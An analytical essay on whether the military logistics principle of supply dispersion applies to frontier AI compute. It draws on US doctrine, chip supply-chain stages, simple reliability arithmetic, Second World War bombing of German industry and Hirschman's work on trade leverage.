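# Dispersing the supply of frontier AI compute: does the military logistics principle apply?

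## What the dispersion principle says and how AI compute is supplied

Military logistics is the work of supplying, moving and maintaining armed forces. One of its principles, dispersion, is that an army should use several supply sources and routes, so that losing any one of them does not stop it.

Developers train and run frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, on specialised chips in data centres. The computing power these chips provide is called compute. The chips come through a long chain of companies, and at several stages only a few firms or countries can do the work. A developer that lost access to one of them might be unable to replace it. An army in that position would look for a second supplier and a second supply route. The question is whether buyers of compute, and governments worried about its supply, should do the same.

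Dispersing supply affects leverage as well as reliability. A supplier that buyers can't replace can influence what they do by threatening to withhold its product, unless carrying out the threat would harm the supplier too much. A new source protects buyers and weakens that leverage, so a company that buys chips and a government that restricts their export may disagree about whether a new factory is good. Dispersion also costs money, and compute spread among many owners is probably harder for regulators to monitor. To weigh these effects, we need to know fairly exactly what the principle claims in its military setting and what a chip goes through before a developer can use it.

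### Huston's principle and the ones that pull against it

In *The Sinews of War* (1966), a history of US Army logistics from 1775 to 1953, the historian James Huston proposed sixteen principles of logistics, including dispersion. This principle holds that multiple sources of supply and multiple lines of communication reduce both enemy interference and congestion on the transport network. In military usage, a line of communication is a route that connects a force with its base, such as a road, railway, sea lane or air corridor.

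Protecting supply from enemy interference and relieving congestion have different requirements. If the enemy cuts one road, a second road can save the army even if it was empty until that morning, provided the trucks can switch to it quickly. Congestion occurs even without an enemy, because every truck is on the same road, and the army has to use both roads at once to relieve it. A planner who wants protection can therefore pay for a source that sits idle, while a planner who wants to relieve congestion needs the extra source in daily use. An army that runs both roads full has solved its traffic problem but has less protection than a second road would seem to provide, since neither road can take the other's trucks.

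The US Army later adopted a set of sixteen principles in a planning document, the Army Strategic Logistic Systems Plan. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Paparone writes in *How Does the Gulf War Measure Up?* that the Army derived them from Huston's, and he uses them to grade the supply of an American corps in 1990 and 1991. Sources differ on the count, and Charles Shrader's encyclopedia entry *Logistics* (updated 2018) credits Huston with fourteen principles.

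More importantly, several of the sixteen principles weigh against dispersion. Economy requires a commander to make the best use of limited logistical resources, and a second depot that duplicates the first ties up guards, trucks and stock that could be used elsewhere. Simplicity favours the plan that is easiest to manage, while two suppliers mean two sets of contracts, specifications and spare parts, and more ways for a delivery to go to the wrong place. Unity of command treats logistics as a function of command and calls for a single authority over it. Dispersion doesn't strictly contradict that, since one commander can run ten depots, but each added source gives the commander more to coordinate and more people who can fail to cooperate.

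Continuity, another principle on the list, gives some support to dispersion without mentioning it. Under this principle, an emergency should not force fundamental changes in how supply works, so a second source has to be working before the first one fails. A supplier that an army would need two years to set up could help it recover eventually, but could not replace the lost supply on the day of the loss.

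Shrader, an experienced student of the subject, thinks Huston's list is too long for practical use. He condenses it and a separate Army list into five headings (concentration, austerity, visibility, mobility and flexibility), leaving out dispersion. His key heading is concentration, by which he means superior combat power at the decisive place and time, so it isn't directly about depots. But under austerity he asks logisticians to avoid "unnecessary duplication of resources", which does apply to depots. In *World War II Logistic Principles At The Operational Level Of War*, a 1993 Naval War College paper, Major Joseph Brown writes that applying logistic principles takes experience and is "as much art as science". He has the planner identify which principles take priority in the situation at hand. Huston's list seems best read the same way, with dispersion as one consideration competing with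 others. Its weight depends on how likely a loss is and how much the spare source costs.

### How American doctrine changed between 2019 and 2023

Official US military doctrine reflects the tension between spare capacity and thrift. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff publish Joint Publication 4-0, the lead manual in their series on logistics for operations that involve more than one branch of the armed forces. Its advice is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it. Two recent editions treat redundancy quite differently.

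The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Logistics* (2019) lists seven principles: responsiveness, simplicity, flexibility, economy, attainability, sustainability and survivability. Brown reports the same seven names from a 1990 test edition. The last two overlap with much of what dispersion means, though dispersion itself is not on the list. Sustainability is the ability to maintain the necessary level of support for as long as the military objectives require. Survivability is an organisation's capacity to prevail in spite of adverse impacts or potential threats. It requires planners to identify critical logistics infrastructure and prepare either to protect it or to cope with its loss. The manual's examples of such infrastructure include industrial centres as well as airfields, seaports, depots and bridges, so factories count as possible targets too.

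The 2019 text describes survivability as "directly affected by dispersion", as well as by the design of logistics processes and the forces a commander assigns to protection. This is weaker than Huston's principle because it makes dispersion only one of three things a commander can adjust. Guarding a single depot well is a legitimate alternative to opening a second one.

A page earlier, under economy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for support that uses the fewest resources within acceptable levels of risk, and they list "the identification and elimination of redundancy" among the key elements of economy. Read strictly, this contradicts the passage on dispersion, because a second depot that nobody needs today is both dispersion and redundancy. But the sentence just before the one on redundancy is about "unneeded" capability, and the definition of economy already allows for risk, so a planner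 could argue that a spare source kept against a real threat is not redundant in the relevant sense. That reading removes the contradiction, but planners would then have to decide how many sources to keep from their estimate of the threat, because the principle of economy doesn't settle it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Logistics* (2023) drops the sentence about eliminating redundancy. It also replaces the separate principles of sustainability and survivability with resilience, which heads the list of eight. Feasibility replaces attainability, and the list gains cooperation and visibility, the second of which matters for the oversight of compute. Resilience is defined as the ability to recover from or adapt to change, including weather, labour disputes and pandemics as well as enemy action. Survivability is now one of the suggested measures for achieving resilience, along with backup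 sources, alternate sites, rapid recovery, redundancy and data portability, which would also suit a cloud customer's contingency plan.

The doctrine used to treat redundancy as something to eliminate. The 2023 edition allows it, but says only that resilience "may involve" such measures. It also keeps the principle of economy, with the same instruction to use the fewest resources within acceptable risk and the same warning that unneeded capability drains the force. A planner may therefore buy a second source, but the burden of justifying it is about the same as before. In the same edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want forces spread out and concentrated only when needed, because adversaries can now strike at greater distance and with less warning. They note that this distribution puts greater demands on logistics.

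A second change concerns the supply chain as a whole. In 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the military supply chain, including the defence industry, "a major competitive advantage" that supports deterrence. In the corresponding sentence of the 2023 edition, they call it "a major critical vulnerability". The 2023 edition cites the fragility of global transport and supply exposed by the COVID-19 pandemic, a fragile defence industry, and rivals able to disrupt logistics inside the United States. The contrast is a little less stark than the quotations suggest, because the 2019 edition already warned of "supply chain wars" in which adversaries infiltrate ordinary business systems. Still, seeing the chain as a vulnerability gives planners a reason to look for where it could break, when they might otherwise mostly try to run it efficiently.

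The US Marine Corps revised its logistics doctrine, MCDP 4, at about the same time and in the same direction. The Marine Corps Association's *MCDP 4, Logistics 2.0* (2023) describes a shift from efficiency to effectiveness, and from supply chains to "supply webs". It lists dispersed capabilities alongside older measures, such as hardening and active defence, as ways for a logistics system to survive attack. Each link in a chain depends on the one before it, whereas a delivery that can't go through one node of a web can go through another. One can check, stage by stage, whether compute is supplied through a chain or a web.

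### From a chip design to rented computing power

An AI chip, or accelerator, begins as a design. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon decide what calculations the chip should do and how data should move through it, and their engineers use specialised software to turn that plan into a layout of billions of transistors. Most design firms own no chip factory. They fit the layout to one manufacturer's production process, so they cannot simply send the same files to another if the first fails to deliver.

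Lithography prints the chip's layout onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. The machine projects a reduced image of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest layers of an advanced chip require extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and ordinary lenses absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. The Dutch company ASML builds and services these machines, but chip factories do the printing themselves. If ASML stopped delivering, the machines already installed would keep printing for a while. Factories that had planned to expand would be affected first, followed by those that needed to replace worn parts.

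Fabrication is the whole process of building circuits on the wafer. The factory, or fab, deposits a thin film of material, prints a pattern on it, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and changes the electrical properties of selected areas. It repeats this cycle over months, for hundreds of steps in all. Contract manufacturers called foundries, such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, do this work for the design firms. Each wafer holds a few dozen large AI processors, some of them defective.

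A processor must be packaged with memory to become an AI accelerator. AI calculations move so much data that the processor would sit idle most of the time if its memory were at the far end of a circuit board. Packaging therefore mounts the two side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, so that they work as one component. This used to be a fairly simple finishing step for chips, but for accelerators it is demanding work that needs its own plants and equipment.

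The memory comes from different factories and mostly from different companies, such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They make high-bandwidth memory by stacking thin memory chips and connecting them vertically. The two streams of production meet at the packaging plant, so a shortage in either one leaves output from the other unused.

Manufacturers then build the accelerators into servers for a data centre, which supplies electricity, removes heat and connects the machines over a fast network. Building a data centre requires land, a grid connection, transformers and cooling equipment, and some of these can take a long time to get. Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators together on one job, so the network inside the building matters about as much as the chips. Answering users' requests with a finished model requires less coordination between accelerators, so operators can spread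 that work over more places.

The last step is rental, because many developers own only part of the hardware they use, or none. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own the largest cloud data centres and build on a scale that few other companies can match. Several of them rent capacity to outside customers, by the hour or on contracts that run for years, and smaller cloud companies do the same. A customer needs only an account and a network connection, so it can start quickly, but it can also lose access quickly. A company that has bought accelerators still has them if the seller later refuses to do business, at least until they age or break. A customer whose cloud provider closes its account loses the use of the hardware and keeps only the data it has copied elsewhere.

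### Second sources and stages

Each of these steps is a stage, meaning that every accelerator must pass through it and losing it stops the chain. A second source is another supplier or site that can provide the same thing, wholly or in part, if the first fails or refuses. Confusing the two can make a supply chain seem more diversified than it is. If a buyer has seven companies in its supply chain and each does a different job, it has seven stages and no second source.

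The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a similar arrangement, in which a point in a military supply network may have multiple supply chains that bring it different supplies and services. A base that gets its fuel from one supplier and its ammunition from another can't keep its tanks fighting if either supplier fails.

The difference is easy to state as arithmetic. Suppose that the sources at any one stage are interchangeable and that nobody holds stocks. Then a stage can handle the sum of what its sources can handle, and the chain as a whole can deliver only as much as its weakest stage:

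output of the chain = the smallest, over all stages, of (the sum of the capacities of the sources at that stage)

Suppose two foundries can each make processors for 60,000 accelerators a month, and one packaging plant can finish 100,000. The chain delivers 100,000 a month because packaging limits output. If one foundry burns down, output falls to 60,000, which hurts buyers but leaves them in business. If the packaging plant burns down, output falls to zero. Building a third foundry of the same size would keep normal output at 100,000 and make the loss of any one foundry harmless, since the other two could still supply 120,000. But losing the packaging plant would still cut output to zero, because all the money went into the stage that was already safer.

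Having more sources at one stage of the supply chain helps protect that stage, but it does not make up for having too few at another. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether AI compute in general is dispersed or concentrated. A chokepoint is a stage that one firm or country controls and that has no ready substitute. Dispersing the other stages does not protect the supply of compute against the loss of that stage.

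The formula's assumption that sources are interchangeable is too optimistic for AI compute. A shell from one depot fits the same gun as a shell from another, but accelerators from different designers may need different software, so a second source often replaces the first only in part and after a delay. The assumption that there are no stocks is too pessimistic, because accelerators already in a data centre keep working after deliveries stop, whereas ammunition is used up when fired. A broken supply chain therefore at first only prevents an established developer from expanding, though it prevents a newcomer with no hardware from starting.

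### The army's vocabulary applied to compute

With stages and sources apart, most of the military terms find a counterpart.

| Army | Compute |
|---|---|
| Source of supply | A supplier at one stage: a foundry, a memory maker, a chip designer, a cloud company |
| Line of communication | Freight between factories; for a tenant, the network link to the data centre |
| Depot or supply point | Stocks of finished chips; accelerators already at work in data centres |
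| Industrial centre | Fabs, packaging plants and the factories that build their machines |
| Enemy interference | Attack, blockade or sabotage, but also a refusal to sell and an export ban |
| Congestion | Queues for foundry, packaging and memory capacity, and for grid connections |
| Commander | No counterpart |

Routes matter much less in supplying AI compute than they do in war. An army moves fuel and shells by the thousand tonnes, and losing a bridge can stop it. Accelerators are small and extremely valuable for their weight, so a shipper who loses one route can usually pay for another, by air if necessary. Huston's principle covers both sources and supply lines, but at the factory end of the compute chain the sources matter more. Physical routes become important again only at the data centre, which cannot change its power line or cooling water as easily as a shipper changes airlines.

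Congestion also occurs in a different place in the compute supply chain. In Huston's version of the principle, the congestion is in traffic, and a second road relieves it even if both roads lead to the same depot. In the compute chain, orders queue for a machine or a plant, and only more capacity at that stage shortens the queue. The earlier point about idle and busy reserves applies here, because when buyers want more chips than the plants can make, nobody keeps a plant idle in reserve. A new foundry that runs full from its first day eases the shortage but adds little spare capacity for an emergency.

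Two rows of the table fit badly enough to put the whole comparison in doubt.

In war the threat to supplies comes from an enemy outside the supply chain, but with compute it may come from the supplier. A manufacturer can favour another customer, a cloud company can close an account, and a government can forbid sales by any supplier under its jurisdiction, even one whose factories are abroad. Dispersion protects an army mainly through distance, which does little against a refusal to supply. Fabs on two continents protect a buyer against an earthquake, but if one company owns both, it can cut the buyer off from both. An enemy gains by destroying a depot, whereas a supplier who refuses a customer loses the sale. The supplier would therefore usually prefer to get its way by threatening to refuse, which leaves room for bargaining.

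Recent doctrine partly addresses this problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the reliability of partners "cannot be assumed" and that access to commercial services is not assured either, because the armed forces compete for them with allies, civilian customers and even adversaries. They also ask planners to allow for "malign vendors", and describe a procedure for vetting contractors to find any that oppose American interests or threaten national security. But excluding bad vendors is a remedy that assumes there are other vendors and that the danger comes from bad intent. A chip company that stops deliveries on its government's orders may bear the customer no ill will and have no hidden allegiance for vetting to reveal.

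The other mismatch is that AI developers have no common commander. An American commander in charge of a region has what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call directive authority for logistics, a statutory power to give binding supply orders to all subordinate forces, such as moving trucks from one division to another. This control is imperfect in practice, and Paparone suspected that units in the Gulf War misreported their stocks to get a larger share. Doctrine also has a looser notion, unity of effort, for partners who cooperate without a common commander, and the 2023 edition adds cooperation to the list of principles. AI developers lack unity of effort too. They are rivals who bid against each other for the output of the same few supply stages, and some of them rent computing power from companies that build competing models.

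This changes what a second source is worth. Suppose there are two developers and two cloud companies, and each cloud company has room for exactly one developer's work. Each developer rents from a different company and names the other company as its backup, so each can truthfully report that it has a second source. If one cloud company fails, its tenant will find the backup full, and half of the total computing power will be gone despite the backup plans. A commander in charge of both cloud companies would have seen that they had no spare capacity between them, and would have either paid for some beforehand or decided afterwards which developer went short. When the developers are rivals, it isn't obvious who would pay for spare capacity, because the buyer might have to share it with a competitor. Who goes short is then decided by contracts, prices or a government.

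## When a second source keeps supplies coming

How much a second source protects a buyer depends on how often sources fail, whether they tend to fail together, and how quickly the surviving source can take over the work. A short calculation covers the first two, and the best evidence on the third comes from German industry under Allied bombing in the Second World War.

### The arithmetic of losing supply

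Imagine a chain of five necessary stages with one source at each. Every source has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure at one stage has no bearing on the others. The chain gets through the year only if all five sources do. The chance of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77.4%, so the chain fails with a probability of 22.6%. For n stages that each fail with probability p:

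chance that the chain fails = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppliers that each fail once in twenty years therefore make a chain that fails about once every four or five.

Now give one stage a second source that can do the whole job alone. That stage fails only if both its sources fail in the same year, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. (This slightly overstates the danger if repairs are quick, because two failures eleven months apart may never overlap.) If m of the n stages have a second source:

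chance that the chain fails = 1 − (1 − p)^(n − m) × (1 − p²)^m

| Stages with a second source | Chance that the chain fails in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| One | 18.8% |
| Two | 14.7% |
| Three | 10.4% |
| Four | 5.9% |
| All five | 1.2% |

A buyer who adds a second source at only one stage still has more than four fifths of the original risk. Each further second source lowers the risk by about four percentage points, and the last lowers it slightly more than the first, so partial dispersion is worse value than complete dispersion. Real stages carry different risks. A second source is three times as useful at a stage that is three times as likely to fail, so a buyer with a limited budget should start with the riskiest stage.

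The figure of 1.2% depends heavily on the two sources failing independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of each source's failures come from a common cause, an event that disables both sources at once. Each source's 5% then splits into 1% from shared events and 4% from its own troubles. Writing β for the shared fraction:

chance that a duplicated stage fails: q = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

chance that the chain fails = 1 − (1 − q)^n

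With β at one fifth, q is 1.16%, and the chain with all five stages duplicated fails with a probability of 5.7%, more than four times the figure for independent sources. Shared events cause most of the remaining risk. Adding a third source at every stage, exposed to the same shared events, would only lower the risk to 4.9%. Keeping two sources and halving the shared fraction to a tenth would lower it to 3.5%. Once there are two sources, making them less alike probably reduces the risk more than adding a third.

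A single cause that disrupts several stages is less of a problem than one that disrupts both sources within a stage, because the latter removes the backup along with the original. If an earthquake stops the only foundry and the only packaging plant together, the supply chain is interrupted once rather than twice, as it would have been by separate accidents, though recovery may take longer.

The calculation also treats a stage as either working or stopped, whereas a second source replaces only the capacity it has or can quickly build. Until it expands, the buyer lives on stocks:

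months of full supply after a loss = stock ÷ (monthly need − surviving capacity)

Suppose a buyer needs 100,000 accelerators a month, has 120,000 in store, and loses its main source. If a second source can make 40,000 a month, the buyer is short by 60,000 a month, and the stock covers that gap for two months. If the second source takes a year to expand, the buyer gets only 40,000 a month for the remaining ten months.

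### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

Allied bombers attacked German industries more or less one at a time, and American investigators went through the factories' records afterwards. The main account is the *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The Survey's staff inspected several hundred plants, cities and other areas and questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving leaders.

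American planners saw ball bearings, which almost every vehicle, aircraft and machine needs, as a chokepoint. About half of Germany's output came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers attacked it, and in September Schweinfurt made only 35% of its previous output. If the other plants held steady, Germany had lost about a third of its production. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of the 228 bombers they sent and did not return for four months.

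Yet the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production". Germany held substantial stocks of bearings, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types. The bombs wrecked buildings far more than the machine tools inside them. A new official with unlimited priority for men and materials got the plants working and began to disperse them. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its earlier level. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) adds that plants the bombers had missed raised their output, and that the bins at aircraft and engine factories were full when the raids began.

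Sweden's direct exports made up about a tenth of Germany's bearing supply, too little to replace a third of production. The Swedish bearing industry also had subsidiaries inside Germany, but they were as exposed to bombing as any German firm.

The economic historians Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, put more weight on slack than on new sources. They cite the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1962 that Germany had more than enough bearings before the raids and could direct the remaining ones to war production. The timing fits this explanation, since stocks, redesign and rationing could help within weeks, while dispersing a plant first required finding a building and workers. The surviving factories did provide a second source, but they had to meet only part of the need.

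John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the survey's directors, later wrote in Outlook India that the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants had been "sadly useless". That seems right for the output of the war economy as a whole, but it doesn't mean Germany was safe. Some factories reportedly ran so short of bearings that they sent motorcycle messengers to Schweinfurt to fetch them by the case, and nobody knows what a third heavy raid in November 1943 would have done. German fighter pilots forced the pause in the raids that gave Germany time for repairs.

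### Aircraft plants and the price of scattering them

The aircraft industry began the war much better placed. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the German Air Ministry had spread plants across central Germany in the 1930s, put new ones in open country and limited the size of buildings. Several companies built each important model, using tools they checked against the same master patterns, so their parts were interchangeable. Most plants worked a single shift. In theory, if bombers had destroyed half the capacity, the other half could have made just as many aircraft by working two shifts.

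In May 1944, bombs knocked out the Posen plant that was the manufacturer Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies. The committee in charge of the aircraft model kept Focke-Wulf's lines going with identical assemblies from the reserves of two other companies, Arado and Fieseler, while Posen's work moved elsewhere. This worked because the parts fitted and the committee had authority over all three firms, two advantages that AI developers usually lack.

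The first attacks still reduced output. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey records that the German air force accepted 725 Messerschmitt 109 fighters in July 1943 and 357 in December. Some of that fall came from bad weather, which delayed acceptance flights, and some from moving plants. In the last week of February 1944 the Allies dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft factories, and within weeks they had hit every one they knew of. Acceptances were nevertheless higher in March than in January. The air force reportedly accepted 39,807 aircraft in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942.

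Dispersal doesn't explain the spring increase, because the government issued its general order to disperse the industry only in February 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributes the increase to plans made six to nine months earlier, full pipelines of parts and a ruthless drive against shortages. The industry also still had idle plant to draw on. Dispersal probably mattered more from the summer. The official in charge planned to split 27 main plants into 729 small ones, and the industry had reached about 300 when the war ended. The small plants were hard to find as well as hard to destroy. Allied intelligence estimated 1944 production at 22,440 aircraft, little more than half the true figure.

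Dispersal took a lot of labour, time and materials. A leading industrialist, Karl Frydag, told the investigators that dispersed production needed 20% more workers, for transport, inspection and tracking down missing parts. Skilled managers were spread thin, toolmakers could not equip so many sites at once, and design changes became almost impossible to make efficiently. Moving engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen set Junkers back three months. Harrison and Voth report that 4,100 factories of all kinds moved in the year to November 1944, and that the moves used more than 70% of the available construction materials.

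It is uncertain how many aircraft Germany failed to build because of dispersal. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that bombing deprived the air force of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when reported production was 53,000. It attributes roughly half of this loss to destroyed plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On those figures, dispersal reduced production by about 9,000 aircraft, or one in eight of those the industry could have built without the bombing. The survey also judged that an industry left in place would probably have lost as many or more.

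German sources gave much larger figures. Harrison and Voth cite estimates that dispersal cost up to half the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters between the summer of 1943 and early 1944. These estimates deserve some suspicion, since the American interrogators complained that every senior official was trying to blame someone else for the failure. But the American figure is also a judgement, made by comparing what the plants could have produced with what they did. The cost was probably large, and nobody seems to have measured it well.

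### What the scattered plants still shared

Dispersal had also created a new weakness by making aircraft production depend on the railways. A factory that once made most of an aircraft on one site now received wings from one town and fuselage sections from another, sometimes several hundred miles apart. Many of the small plants did the same work as another plant, so each operation had a second source. But all of them needed trains, and the railways became one more necessary stage with no substitute.

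The whole economy had this weakness to some degree. Mierzejewski (2017) argues in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* that arms production depended on the German National Railway, because industry ran on coal that came by rail and inland waterway. Harrison and Voth describe how the British Bombing Survey Unit compared 31 railway districts through 1944. Shipments fell steeply from August, and the 23 districts under air attack accounted for the entire fall. War production fell one or two months later.

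The British team had a stake in this result, since its leader, Solly Zuckerman, had argued for bombing transport during the war. The comparison between districts is harder to dismiss than his opinion, but it shows only that the attacks stopped trains. The claim that this reduced war production rests on two declines that happened close together, while Germany was also losing territory and fuel. In January 1945, for example, Germany almost entirely stopped making aircraft other than jets because it had too little petrol to fly them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey considers it impossible to say how much each form of attack contributed, but it concludes that dispersal "defeated its own purpose" because it depended on transport. By the end of the war, Germany was trying to concentrate production again, in mines and under concrete domes.

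### Thirteen oil plants within reach of the same bombers

Germany's synthetic oil industry, which turned coal into fuel, was its only source of aviation petrol. It had thirteen plants, and three more that opened in 1944 added a little output. By July 1944 bombers had hit every major plant, even though the number of plants had made this stage look well dispersed.

| Monthly output of the synthetic plants | Before the attacks | Summer 1944 | September 1944 |
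|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 310,000 tons | 107,000 tons (June) | 17,000 tons |
| Aviation petrol | 175,000 tons (April) | 30,000 tons (July) | 5,000 tons |

The government put as many as 350,000 men on repairing, rebuilding and dispersing the plants. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, these were vast, complex structures that were hard to break up, and the programme to scatter them or put them underground was unfinished when the war ended. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly working again only about ten days after the first raid on 12 May 1944, and it reached 75% of capacity by early July. But the bombers returned each time it recovered, attacking it 22 times in all. From the first raid to the end of the war, its output averaged 9% of capacity. Germany used up almost all its oil stocks in six months.

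The damage spread because the plants also supplied other industries. Two of the plants made 60% of the country's nitrogen, an ingredient of explosives and fertiliser. The largest synthetic rubber works, at Schkopau, stopped because its hydrogen came from the fuel plant at Leuna, a dependency that a list of rubber factories would not have shown.

The ability to disperse does not fully explain why Germany's ball bearing industry survived bombing and its oil industry did not. The Allies dropped 481,400 tons of bombs on Germany in the second half of 1944, against 150,700 in all of 1943, and by then they had fighters to escort the bombers all the way. If they had hit Schweinfurt with that force every few weeks, bearing production might have collapsed as oil production did. The oil plants show that thirteen sources give little protection against an opponent who can reach all of them and strike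 again before crews can repair them.

### Red Hill

A more recent decision concerned Red Hill, a single large store of fuel for the US armed forces in Hawaii. Its builders put the tanks inside a mountain during the Second World War to protect them from Japanese attack. According to The Washington Times (2022), fuel leaked into a drinking-water well, sickened nearly 6,000 people in military housing and forced nearly 4,000 families to move.

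In March 2022 the US Defense Secretary ordered the armed forces to empty the fuel store and close it permanently. In *Statement by Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III on the Closure*, Austin (2022) gave a strategic reason first. He said central storage on this scale probably made sense in 1943 but makes "a lot less sense now", because American forces are spread across the Indo-Pacific, threats are more sophisticated and technology is better. He said the forces already drew much of their fuel from dispersed points at sea and on land, and would expand that system faster. He also cited the military's duty to look after the land it uses, and promised to clean up the water.

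The leak probably forced the decision to close Red Hill, since the strategic case against one big store had been known long before 2022. Dispersed fuelling probably made the closure feasible. The official reasons do support dispersion, which makes Red Hill an appealing example for its advocates. Building the tanks inside a mountain was meant to protect them from bombs, and it didn't help when the tanks themselves failed.

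### Stocks, hardening, repair and substitution

Each of these cases involved something besides a second source. Germany kept stocks, protected some sites, repaired others and found ways to do without. A buyer of compute could do the same, but some of these options suit AI chips better than others because chips lose value so quickly.

Stockpiling protects against any kind of interruption, including a supplier's refusal to sell, so it also affects bargaining. Its cost depends on how well the goods keep. Fuel in a sound tank is nearly as useful a year later. But if the same money buys 40% more computing power each year, an accelerator stored for a year provides only 71% of the computing power its price would then buy, and its owner has lost a year's use of it. A reserve meant to last for years would be largely obsolete by the time anyone needed it.

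A buyer can reduce the loss by rotating the stock, installing the oldest chips first and replacing them with new ones. With three months' supply in store, each chip is three months old when it is installed, a loss of about 8% on the same assumption. The stock lasts three months if deliveries stop completely, and six if a second source can cover half the need. It makes more sense to store things that age slowly and take a long time to replace, such as transformers for a data centre or spare parts for chip-making machines. The best reserve of chips is probably the chips already in use, since they do useful work as they age.

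Hardening means making a site difficult to damage, and it suits plants that are impractical to divide. German submarine pens had concrete roofs twelve feet thick, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey reports that bombs did not get through them. But a hardened site still depends on power, water and roads from outside. The car and engine maker Daimler-Benz moved machinery into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg but left it on the local power supply, which bombing often interrupted. In March 1945 an attack on a nearby railway bridge cut the plant's power cables and damaged its main water plant and access road, but did no serious harm inside the mine. Data centres have the same exposed connections, and this weakness matters more after the 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf.

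Hiding a factory was sometimes cheaper than putting it underground. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey gives Messerschmitt's comparison of a wooden factory in a forest with an underground one. The forest factory took two months to build and cost 700,000 marks, while the underground one cost over 4 million and was still unfinished after ten months. Allied intelligence never pinpointed any of the forest factories. Builders of large data centres can hardly do the same, because a large data centre needs a heavy power line and gives off a lot of heat.

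Rapid repair costs little until something breaks, and it doesn't require a stockpile of chips that become outdated in storage. It worked in Germany largely because heavy machine tools survived under the rubble. The machines in a modern chip factory are far more delicate, so repair would probably work less well there than it did in Germany. It is more promising for power and cooling equipment, provided spare parts are in stock. Repair doesn't help when a supplier has decided not to deliver.

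Substitution best suits goods that age quickly, because it requires no stockpile. When nitrogen ran short, Germany took it from farming, which had received 54% of the supply for the 1943–44 crop year, and gave it to explosives makers. By the end of 1944, farming had little left to give up, and factories were filling shells partly with rock salt. An AI developer could likewise move accelerators from less valuable to more valuable work, use smaller models or keep older chips running. As with nitrogen, this lasts only while there is less valuable work to give up.

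A short-term rotating stock of accelerators and a plan for substitution can cover the first months after losing a supplier. Neither can meet a developer's need for more compute every year, so the developer also needs another supplier already in production.

### When dispersion is worth its price

Before paying for that source, a buyer should ask what could stop both suppliers together. The oil plants were exposed to the same bombers, and the aircraft plants depended on the same railways. Compute suppliers might share a power grid, a machine maker, or a government with authority over both companies. A map won't reveal all of these, so the buyer has to trace each supplier's own inputs, as someone studying German rubber production would have had to trace its hydrogen supply.

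The second source must also deliver enough usable output before stocks run out, and the other weak stages in the supply chain need backup too. If the source serves several customers, the buyer needs a contractual right to its output in an emergency, because there may be no committee to redirect a rival's supplies to the buyer.

Even when all this holds, the protection has a limited value. A rough test compares what the source costs with the losses it prevents:

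yearly value of a second source = fall in the chance of a stoppage × cost of a stoppage

In the five-stage example, duplicating the first stage lowers the yearly risk of a stoppage by 3.9 percentage points. If a stoppage would cost $1 billion, the second source is worth up to about $39 million a year. Duplicating the fifth stage, when the other four already have second sources, is worth $47 million if failures are independent and about $37 million if a fifth of failures are shared.

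Dispersing production reduced Germany's aircraft output by perhaps an eighth, which may have been worthwhile while the country was being bombed. A chip buyer with a 5% chance each year of losing its supplier for a year loses, on average, 5% of its annual supply. Giving up an eighth of supply every year to avoid that loss would not be worthwhile unless a stoppage would do far more harm than the missing chips alone.

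## When a second source weakens a supplier's threats

So far, the value of a second source has been calculated only from stoppages that happen. A supplier can also gain by threatening a stoppage without carrying it out. If the buyer gives in, deliveries continue and trade statistics show no disruption, even though the buyer has paid a higher price, changed a policy or promised to stop dealing with someone else.

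Suppose a manufacturer earns $100 million a year with its usual supplier and would earn $20 million without it. If it believes the supplier's threat to cut it off, it should accept any demand that costs less than $80 million. If it keeps a second supplier ready and could earn $70 million using that supplier alone, the largest demand worth accepting falls to $30 million, even if it still buys everything from the first. How much it should pay to keep the alternative ready against such demands depends on how likely they are and how much of the gap in earnings the supplier could extract, regardless of the chance of a factory fire.

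### Hirschman on dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of power between states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He distinguished two ways trade makes a country stronger. The supply effect is that imports provide things the country needs, including materials for war. The influence effect is that a government's ability to interrupt trade gives it power over other countries that have come to need that trade. Germany's trouble with oil and ball bearings concerned the supply effect.

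The size of the influence effect depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard the trade would be to replace. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) restates this in terms of how well a country could find other suppliers and buyers if the relationship ended. Dependence can differ greatly between the two sides. A small country that sends $4 billion of its $10 billion of annual exports to a large neighbour depends on it for 40% of its foreign sales. If the neighbour imports $400 billion a year, it gets only 1% of its imports from the small country, and losing them would barely affect it. Hirschman therefore thought small countries should avoid doing too much of their trade with any one great power.

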